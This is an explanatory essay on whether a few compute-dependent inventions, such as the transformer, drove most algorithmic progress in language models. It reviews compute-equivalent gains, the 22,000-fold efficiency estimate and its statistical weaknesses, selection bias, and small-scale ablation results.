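# Did a Few Compute-Dependent Inventions, Such as the Transformer, Drive Most Algorithmic Progress in AI?

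## What does it mean to say that AI algorithms have improved?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Along with faster chips and larger budgets, it is one of the main reasons AI systems have become so much more capable since 2012. For language models, which learn to predict text and underlie chatbots, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trace most of the gain they can reconstruct to two changes, and argue that both help far more in large training runs than in small ones. If they are right, much of what looks like the result of a steady stream of inventions is a by-product of growing computing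 budgets.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Developers train a language model by running a large body of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 28,000 times as much.

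Loss measures how badly a model predicts text; lower is better. Its exponential, perplexity, is easier to picture: a loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero, and the part that always remains is the irreducible loss. The rest falls with compute in a regular way, which researchers describe with a fitted formula, a scaling law:

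L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E the irreducible loss, A a constant, and α the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Fits for recent models give exponents of roughly 0.09 to 0.15. With an exponent of 0.10, ten times more compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss.

"Algorithm" has a broad meaning in this literature. Gundlach and colleagues count everything about training except the compute, including the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. The two network designs that matter most for what follows are the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the transformer. An LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Each step needs the result of the previous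 one, so a thousand tokens take a thousand sequential steps, however many processors are free. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all large language models, instead relies on attention, an operation that compares each token directly with all the earlier ones. It can process every token of a training text at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, regard this parallel processing as the transformer's key benefit.

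### Putting a number on an improvement

Suppose a new algorithm reaches a lower loss than an old one with the same compute. The difference in loss is a poor measure of the improvement, because a drop of 0.1 takes little extra compute at one level of loss and a great deal at another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They meant it for techniques that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it works for any change. If the new algorithm is trained with compute C, and the old one would need about C′ to match its performance, the gain is C′/C. Both algorithms have to run with well-chosen settings, or the ratio will partly measure bad tuning.

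Suppose that with 10²⁰ FLOP, the old algorithm reaches a loss of 3.0 and the new one reaches 2.9. If the old algorithm needs 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach 2.9, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient. If the old algorithm's loss levels off above 2.9, no amount of compute is enough and the gain is undefined. The old algorithm is called the reference algorithm, and the gain depends heavily on which reference is chosen.

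Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. A developer who trains with 10²⁰ FLOP on the new algorithm has 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of effective compute, in units of the old algorithm. If the developer also uses ten times as much training compute, effective compute rises to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, fifty times the starting point. This last figure is correct only if the gain is still 5 in the larger run, which is disputed.

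### The AlexNet measurement

The best-known early measurement of this kind comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute successive networks needed to match AlexNet. They set the target at 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. (A top-5 answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.) They retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and calculated each one's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes it needed to reach the target.

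GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, 44 times less. The required compute halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip efficiency, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Each GoogLeNet pass took more than twice as many operations as an AlexNet pass, but GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, with half as many operations in each.

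The factor of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training stopped and on the accuracy target. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that they would have reported a factor of 30 if training had stopped there. The choice of target can matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated pace of progress varies by around a factor of ten between easy and difficult accuracy targets. For example, VGG-11, one of the retrained networks, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach any accuracy that both could achieve. It therefore counts as worse than AlexNet if the target is low, and as an unlimited improvement if the target is higher than AlexNet can reach. However, when Hernandez and Brown tried one harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, they got nearly the same pace, with the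 required compute halving every 17 months.

Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in the largest AI training runs by the 25-fold AlexNet gain over those years. They called this calculation speculative and thought that 25 was probably too low for the largest systems, partly because the transformer had matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute after only three years. But they had measured the 25-fold gain at AlexNet's modest level of performance and were applying it to much larger runs.

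The same method works for language, with loss in place of accuracy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026. It adds that a fuller accounting would have to address dependence on scale.

### A parallel shift and a change of slope

A measurement at one target compares two algorithms at a single point. A graph of reducible loss against training compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, shows how they compare elsewhere. On this graph, a scaling law is a straight line sloping downwards, and a larger exponent makes it steeper. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes two ways in which an improvement can change the line. A scale-invariant improvement shifts the whole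 line to the left, parallel to the old one, so the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere, and so is the compute-equivalent gain. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the distance widens as compute grows.

In a hypothetical example, the old algorithm has an exponent of 0.10. Two new algorithms are each twice as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but the shifted one keeps the exponent of 0.10, while the steeper one has an exponent of 0.12.

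| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old | Reducible loss, shifted | Gain, shifted | Reducible loss, steeper | Gain, steeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 4.00 | 3.73 | 2 | 3.73 | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.26 | 1.18 | 2 | 0.94 | 20 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.40 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.24 | 200 |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP the two new algorithms are indistinguishable, but at 10²⁵ one saves half the compute and the other saves 99.5 percent. For two straight lines, the gain is a power of compute with exponent α_new/α_old − 1. In the example that exponent is 0.2, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6. A small error in the exponents can therefore cause a large error in the estimated gain. If α_new were 0.115 instead of 0.12, the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 63 instead of 200.

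If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, and nobody invents anything further, the steeper algorithm's gain over the old one still rises by about a third every year. Progress over the same years is zero when measured against the steeper algorithm itself. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that an observer who keeps an old reference algorithm can mistake the widening lead of one invention for a succession of new ones.

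For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, and a figure such as "20-fold" as its value at one level of compute. The gain also depends on the direction of the comparison, as Anson Ho noted in an earlier essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the old algorithm in the example needs 20 times more compute to match the steeper one, but the steeper one needs only about 12 times less to match the old one. If the lines were parallel, the two numbers would be equal.

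The distinction also applies when researchers measure test scores instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line to capability against the logarithm of compute. They hold the slope constant and estimate algorithmic progress from the rise in the intercept. They point out that an innovation that changed the slope might bring larger efficiency gains at larger scales.

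### Two meanings of "compute-dependent"

Some authors write "compute-dependent" and others write "scale-dependent", and not all of them mean the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues require only that the gain from a change varies with compute, and in the cases that interest them, it grows. Sanderson and colleagues also require that the change brings little benefit, or does harm, at low compute and brings large benefits at high compute. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this pattern to a familiar one in computer science. A method that takes 1,000 × N steps to handle N items is slower than one that takes N² steps when N is below 1,000, but at a million items it is a thousand times faster.

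Sanderson and colleagues looked for the pattern in two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, went from 0.52 to 0.96. Both gains rose with model size but stayed below 1, so both changes still made the larger model less compute-efficient, though by less than they did the smaller one. That these two changes bring large benefits at high compute is still an inference from other work.

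Any change that fits this narrower definition is also scale-dependent, but some scale-dependent changes don't fit it. The steeper algorithm in the table, for example, is already twice as good in the smallest run. It would count as compute-independent in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay by one of Sanderson's co-authors (Josephson, 2025), because that class includes benefits that appear at small scale and then "continue or accelerate". The transformer is hard to classify. Josephson calls it compute-dependent, yet in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues it already beat the LSTM severalfold in very small models. The wider definition is more useful for explaining a large total, which depends on how fast gains grow, regardless of the scale at which they first appear.

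### Three claims in one

The idea that a few compute-dependent inventions drove most algorithmic progress combines three claims. The first is that a few changes account for most of the total gain. The second is that the gains from those changes grow with training compute. The third is that most of the gain would not have appeared without growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues defend the first two with measurements and extrapolation, and are more tentative about the third. The changes they name are the replacement of LSTMs by transformers and the move from the Kaplan allocation, a 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, to the better Chinchilla allocation of 2022.

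How much of AI's algorithmic progress came from a few inventions depends on how their shares are calculated. Gains multiply, so the usual method is to add their logarithms and give each change its share of the sum. If one change brings a 100-fold gain and another a 10-fold gain, the total is 1,000-fold and the larger change has a two-thirds share. But removing the larger change would leave only a 10-fold gain, a loss of 99 percent. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent changes account for "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain, but gives no calculation. If that figure means the loss from removing those changes, their share by the usual method could be much smaller, as in this example.

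None of the three claims implies the others. For example, if one invention brings a 100-fold gain at every amount of compute and ten small changes bring 10 percent each, the invention's log share is 83 percent. Progress is then concentrated, but the gains don't depend on scale, and a developer with a fixed compute budget gets all of them.

Progress could also consist of forty changes, each giving a 1.20-fold gain in small runs and a 1.21-fold gain in the largest. All of them would be scale-dependent, but no small group would account for most of the progress. Together they would give a gain of about 1,470-fold in small runs and 2,050-fold in the largest, so most of the gain would have arrived without any growth in compute.

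Growth in compute can also be essential when progress is neither concentrated nor scale-dependent. Suppose researchers could find fifty equally useful, scale-invariant changes only by running many expensive experiments. All of them would have worked on 2012 computers, but researchers with the budgets of that time would have missed most of them.

If the claims about concentration and scale are both true, progress could have stalled without more compute. A simple model from Cunningham and colleagues shows how. The conventional assumption is that capability equals algorithm quality (A) times training compute (T). In their extreme alternative, it equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms don't increase capability until there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100 under either formula. Doubling A alone raises capability to 200 under the conventional formula but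 leaves it at 100 under the alternative.

But Cunningham and colleagues also offer another reading of the same evidence, that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because growing compute made them worth having. If compute budgets had stayed flat, researchers would have had reason to look for improvements that work in small runs, and they might have found more of them. Experiments that compare how existing algorithms scale cannot settle this, because they leave out algorithms that nobody had reason to look for.

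## How was the total gain in training efficiency estimated, and how reliable is the estimate?

The total gain, a factor of 22,000, is an observational estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for a few hundred language models and fitted a formula that relates each model's loss to its size, training data and publication date. They then extended the fitted trend over nine years. Nobody trained a 2014 algorithm and a 2023 algorithm side by side to compare the compute they needed.

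### Fitting a rate of progress to published models

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran the tests themselves for 25 of them. They measured performance by perplexity on three standard test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the data needed for the analysis, which were perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper, so that papers with many similar models don't have too much influence on the result.

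Their starting point is the scaling law from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which splits the reducible loss into two parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first fraction is the loss from having too small a model, and the second is the loss from having too little data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so increasing either N or D requires more compute.

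To bring in algorithms, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ a reference year, and a and b are constant rates of progress. If b is 0.69, for example, the value of a token of training data doubles every year. The same rates apply to every developer and every amount of compute. The formula therefore assumes a parallel shift of the scaling line and cannot represent an invention that makes the line steeper.

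With these substitutions the data term becomes B/D^β · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀)), where β_year = b × β. The fit then yields two numbers for data. β measures how fast the loss falls as datasets grow, and β_year measures how fast it falls with the date when the dataset stays the same size. The rate of progress is the ratio β_year/β. If a year lowers the loss by as much as doubling the data would, data efficiency has doubled in a year. The doubling time for effective data is

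T_D = ln 2 × β/β_year

The doubling time for effective parameters, T_N, has the same form. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

For data, the preprint's β is 0.040 and its β_year is 0.036, which gives a growth rate of 0.90 a year and a doubling time of about nine months. For parameters, the values are 0.068 and 0.004, so the growth rate is only 0.06 a year and doubling takes almost twelve years. The two rates add up to 0.96 a year, so effective compute doubles every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median doubling time of 8.4 months, which they got by repeating the fit on 100 random resamples of the data.

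Taken literally, this fit implies that nearly all the progress came from better use of data. But neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one estimate is high, the other is low, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since noted that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result, so that most of the gain appeared to come from better use of parameters.

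Ho and colleagues compared 15 forms of the formula above, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, for about 90 specifications in total. To choose among them, they fitted each specification to all the models except one, predicted the loss of the missing model, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred form lets A and B differ between the three test texts but keeps a single set of exponents and a single rate of progress. It explains about 91 percent of the variation in loss among the left-out models. It also sets the irreducible loss E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate E precisely.

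### From eight months to 22,000

The paper exists in two versions with different numbers. After the preprint of March 2024, Ho and colleagues rechecked the dataset, corrected errors, and published a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. For the revised version, they also switched from pooling the ten specifications that predicted best to pooling the best variant of each form, which better reflects how much the forms disagree. The last column of the table shows each median compounded over nine years.

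| Version | Estimate | Median doubling time (months) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred form | 8.4 | not given | 4.5–14.3 | 7,400 |
| Preprint | Pooled | 7.8 | not given | 1.5–17.6 | 15,000 |
| Conference | Preferred form | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 | 2.4–14.8 | 210,000 |
| Conference | Pooled | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 0.9–24.6 | 22,000 |

(The conference version at one point labels the interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months as 95 percent. The published abstract gives it, rounded, as a 90 percent interval, which fits the wider 95 percent range in a footnote.)

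Nine years contain 14.4 doublings of 7.5 months each, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The median doubling times in the table differ by little more than two months, but over nine years they compound to gains ranging from 7,400-fold to 210,000-fold. The intervals give a much wider range. A doubling every 22.5 months would give a gain of only 28-fold, and a doubling every 1.7 months would give about 10¹⁹. Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of the very short doubling times, but the long ones are harder to dismiss.

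The calculation starts in 2014, the year of the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute. Later work, such as that of Gundlach and colleagues, often applies the 22,000-fold gain to the whole period from 2012 to 2023, but doubling every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold. The difference matters when comparing the total with a reconstruction that covers all eleven years.

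Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive. They did not observe a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in their data. This is partly to be expected, since early researchers rarely trained language models with enough compute to allow such a large saving. But they also warn that the extrapolation does not account for scale, since some old techniques may stop helping in larger runs and some recent ones may do little in small runs. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that applying every modern innovation would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

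A cruder check in the conference version gives slower progress. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that reached about the same perplexity as a given earlier one, and tracked how much compute they used. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, an early large transformer, halved every 11.7 months. The compute needed to match ALiBi, a later transformer, halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, the total gain would have been about 600-fold at the first rate and 90-fold at the second. Each rate comes from only a handful of models, so both are less reliable than the main estimate. They also cover only the years after the transformer was introduced. If the transformer produced a large share of the total gain all at once, progress would be expected to be slower afterwards.

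However, the full dataset shows no such slowdown. Ho and colleagues let the pace change at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020, and the median pace was faster after the change for every year they tried. The difference was large only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and data from before 2017 are sparse. They consider the test too weak to rule out smaller changes.

The result also depends on how training data is counted. The main estimate uses the size of the dataset, but many models passed over the same text several times, and some papers report hundreds of passes. Counting every token each time a model processed it cuts the conference version's median doubling time from 6.1 months to 3.0. Assuming a single pass wherever the number of passes is unknown cuts it further, to 1.7 months, with an interval so wide that it includes no progress at all. Giving repeated passes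 less weight, under the same assumption, brings it back up to 5.8 months. Ho and colleagues have good reason to distrust the first two counts, because a model learns much less from the tenth pass over a text than from the first, but a robust method's results would not vary this much.

### What the estimate gives to the transformer

To estimate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added one term to the formula, a constant factor that multiplies the loss of every transformer in the dataset. The dataset contained 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. In the preprint, this factor lowered a transformer's loss by 4.6 percent.

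This small percentage corresponds to a large compute-equivalent gain because the fitted exponents are so low. With exponents of 0.068 and 0.040, and the best division of compute between parameters and data, the loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.025, so lowering it by 4.6 percent takes about 6.5 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues report a median gain of 7.2-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Since log 7 is about 20 percent of log 20,000, they credit the transformer with about a fifth of the total gain, or nearly two years of progress. In the conference version, the loss reduction is 5.4 percent, the gain is 9.6-fold (90 percent interval 4.3 to 34.5), and the transformer's share of the total gain on a log scale is 23 percent.

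Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain from the transformer, which would be about 41 percent of the total gain on a log scale. Neither version of Ho and colleagues' paper reports that result. The closest number in both versions is a 61-fold gain in translation, which they quote from Hernandez and Brown. That number concerns a different task and did not come from Ho and colleagues' regression.

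The estimate of 7 to 10 has several weaknesses. The method represents the transformer's advantage as a constant factor, so the estimated advantage is almost the same at every scale (6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵ in the preprint). The method therefore could not have detected an advantage that grows quickly with compute. Others who give the transformer a larger share mostly do so by letting its advantage grow with compute. Ho and colleagues also did not control for how much preceding text each model could use. Transformers use long passages better than recurrent networks do, so a test with more than 1,000 tokens of context might favour them more. In the conference version, three of the alternative forms give the transformer a notably larger gain than the preferred form does.

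### Unequal algorithms within the same year

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year had equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result.

Suppose that in any given year, the developers with better algorithms also train on more data. Both lower the loss of their models, but the regression includes only the amount of data, so it attributes the benefit of the better algorithms to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and since the rate of progress is β_year/β, progress looks slower than it was. If the developers with better algorithms instead use less data, the models with the most data have worse algorithms, so more data seems to help less than it does, and progress looks faster than it was. This omitted-variable bias would disappear if the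 differences in algorithms were unrelated to the amount of data or compute, but developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller experiments.

Whitfill proves that, in a simplified setting where only data limit the loss, the bias in the estimated rate of progress has the opposite sign to the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality. The proof assumes that datasets grew over time, that more data lowers the loss, that algorithms improved, and that the relation between data and algorithm quality is not too strongly negative.

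It is unclear whether the correlation is positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers, which would make it positive and the published estimate too low. But a company whose algorithms are good enough to produce the leading model from a modest dataset has little reason to use a bigger one, which would make the correlation negative and the estimate too high.

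Whitfill finds one hint that the estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues estimated β, the data exponent, at 0.04, but experiments that avoid this bias by varying the amount of data while holding the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Dividing the same β_year by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes estimated progress about nine times slower. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

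Because the factor of nine applies to the yearly growth rate, the full correction would shrink a 22,000-fold total gain to about 3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a 7.9-fold gain between a small LSTM and a small modern transformer alone, so the full correction looks too large.

Whitfill's own algebra also suggests that something besides selection must explain part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37. The ninefold figure corrects only β, but in the proof selection distorts both β and β_year, because a negative correlation lowers β and raises β_year. If selection explained the whole gap, β_year would have to be corrected downwards too. The corrected rate of progress would then be negative if the datasets in the sample had grown by more than about 12 percent a year. Language-model datasets surely grew faster than that, but nobody thinks that algorithms got worse.

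Ho and colleagues had noticed the low exponent and offered their own explanation. About 80 percent of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, a scaling law with low exponents and one with high exponents have similar slopes. The slopes differ mainly for smaller and larger runs, where the dataset has few models, so the two laws fit the data almost equally well.

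They also considered whether leaving out the irreducible loss had lowered the exponents. They gave this little weight, because adding the term barely changed the result. But in that check the fitted irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was zero, so the formula was almost the same as before. Gundlach and colleagues use an irreducible loss of 1.9 for the text in their own experiments. If 1.9 of a total loss of 3 is irreducible, treating all of it as reducible makes the exponent look nearly three times too small. This error would be fairly harmless, because it shrinks β_year by about the same factor and leaves the ratio intact. To the extent that this error explains the low exponent, the estimated pace needs no correction.

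To see how large the selection bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. Whitfill generated artificial losses in which data efficiency truly improved by 45 percent a year, varied the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality, and then estimated the rate in the usual way. The estimate was 16.5 percent a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93 percent with a correlation of −0.5. Compounded continuously over nine years, the true rate gives a 57-fold gain, while the two estimates give about 4-fold and 4,300-fold. Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously, because they depend on an assumption about how much algorithms differ between developers. But the correlations are not extreme, and no one could detect them from the published data.

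### Compute and the calendar

Training runs grew over the same years in which algorithms improved, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two contributions hard to separate. Unlike selection bias, this problem would remain even if all developers used the same algorithms in any given year.

The problem is worst if gains depend on scale. A formula with fixed exponents can then make the widening lead of a single invention, such as the transformer, look like steady yearly progress. To estimate how strong this effect could be, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers (which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text) that differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Their compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, although nobody invents anything after the first model. The gain doubles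 every 17 months, which on a log scale is nearly half the pace that Ho and colleagues found. This figure depends on a long extrapolation from small experiments, but it shows that growth in compute could produce much of the measured trend.

Ho and colleagues tested whether exponents had changed. One alternative formula gives transformers their own exponents. Another lets the exponents drift over time but has no yearly rate of progress, and a third has both. In the preprint, the formula with drifting exponents alone predicted the left-out models about as badly as formulas with no algorithmic progress. The other two did almost as well as the preferred formula, with mean squared errors of 0.0500 and 0.0486, against 0.0486 for the preferred formula. In the formula with both drifting exponents and a yearly rate, nearly all the progress came through the yearly rate, and Ho and colleagues concluded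 that changes in exponents had been negligible.

That conclusion seems too strong. If compute and date rise together, a formula with a yearly rate and one with a steeper line for transformers make similar predictions for most published models, so their errors should be similar whichever is true. The conference version weakens the case further, because it ranks both the form with separate transformer exponents and the combined form slightly ahead of the preferred one in predictive accuracy, although its text still describes the preferred form as the best.

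In the preprint, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the transformer's effect from everything else by leaving transformers out of the dataset. This removed half the data, leaving too little to tell whether progress was just as fast without the transformer. The median doubling time was 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full dataset, but the 95 percent interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that algorithms got worse.

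The dataset lacks models that break the historical pattern, such as LSTMs trained with the amount of compute typical of 2023 or modern transformers trained with the amount typical of 2014. Researchers have little reason to publish such models, so answering the question requires controlled experiments.

### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu developed the method of fitting a scaling law that includes a date, and they developed it for image recognition. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. They assumed a constant yearly rate because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warned against concluding that progress had been constant.

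They were motivated partly by how strongly the measured pace depends on the accuracy target. They estimated halving times for several targets on ImageNet, counting only a network's first guess. At 60 percent accuracy, a little below AlexNet's level, the required compute halved every 7.7 months. At 84 percent it halved every 5.4 months, and at 88 percent every 0.67 months. Most of the difference arises between 84 and 88 percent, near the limit of what the best networks could do at the time.

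Estimates for language models have a milder version of the same problem. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues compared models at the performance levels of Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, a large model from 2021. The doubling times were 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months, so the longest was 2.5 times the shortest.

Fitting one formula to all the models removes the need to pick a performance target, but it assumes that the gain is the same at every target. If it isn't, the fitted rate is a kind of average over the performance levels that are well represented in the data. Reaching a harder target usually takes a larger training run, so if gains grew with compute, progress would be faster at harder targets. The same pattern would appear if old networks stopped improving beyond a certain level of performance, and the ImageNet figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

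### A later view from one of the authors

Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 paper, wrote in the 2026 essay for Epoch AI that Whitfill's argument was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The essay lists the paper's result as a 3-fold gain per year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. This interval, which Ho calculated from updated data, is wider than the one in the original paper. Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, but correcting it made little difference to the numbers.

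Ho's best guess has nevertheless risen to about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent credible interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate covers all of training, including the stages after a model has learned to predict text, and counts better data as well as better algorithms, so it does not revise the figure of 22,000. Ho is unsure whether progress was equally fast before the recent growth of those later stages.

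Ho still believes in gains of several-fold a year, mainly because different methods, including newer ones that use benchmark scores, all show fast progress. This agreement makes it somewhat less likely that the result comes from an error in one dataset or formula. It does less to rule out selection bias, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate that relies on published models, and estimates with the same bias would still agree. Ho describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and declines to defend any particular number.

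The 22,000-fold estimate is too uncertain to expect an exact match. At 1.5-fold a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' updated interval, the gain over nine years would be only about 38-fold. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. This rate is below Ho and colleagues' central estimate but well within the range consistent with their data, so the shortfall is not in itself evidence of missing inventions.

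## How much do individual changes add when tested on small models?

In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a network with an older version, train both the original and the modified network, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Every comparison requires new training runs, so ablations are usually small. Gundlach and colleagues trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. That takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly an eight-millionth of their compute budget for 2023.

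They set the target at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version of the network reached. This is a perplexity of about 200, so the models being compared still predict text poorly. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each version. They tried three values, then tested values outside that range if the best one wasn't the default.

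| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalization | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | under 1.05 |

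The activation function is the non-linear step inside each layer. GeLU applies a smooth threshold to each value, while SwiGLU also multiplies pairs of values, so that one scales the other. SwiGLU needs extra parameters, which the 17 percent gain already accounts for. Position encoding supplies the order of the tokens, which attention alone ignores. The 2017 transformer added sine and cosine waves to each token's representation. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the result depends on how far apart two tokens are.

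Normalization rescales the values inside the network to keep training stable. The original transformer normalized after each layer, but current ones normalize before it, and that change gave the largest gain in the table. RMSNorm is a simplified LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. The optimizer updates the parameters. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) uses one learning rate for all of them, while AdamW adapts the step size for each. The schedule determines how the learning rate changes during training.

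All of these gains are less than twofold, and some depend on the set-up. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to vary with that length. Other estimates of rotary encoding's gain range from 10 to 70 percent. The optimizer result depends on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD in batches of more than 128 text sequences, but they cite recent work in which SGD, with the right settings, performed almost as well as AdamW. This measure also misses some benefits. For example, RMSNorm and better schedules make training runs less likely to fail.

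### Why the gains do not simply multiply

Studies of algorithmic progress usually assume that separate gains multiply. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that combined the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule but kept the AdamW optimizer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

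The comparison with the LSTM adds little independent evidence. At a fixed loss, the gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer must equal the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer times the gain from the Retro Transformer to the modern one. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1 for the first step, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four components.

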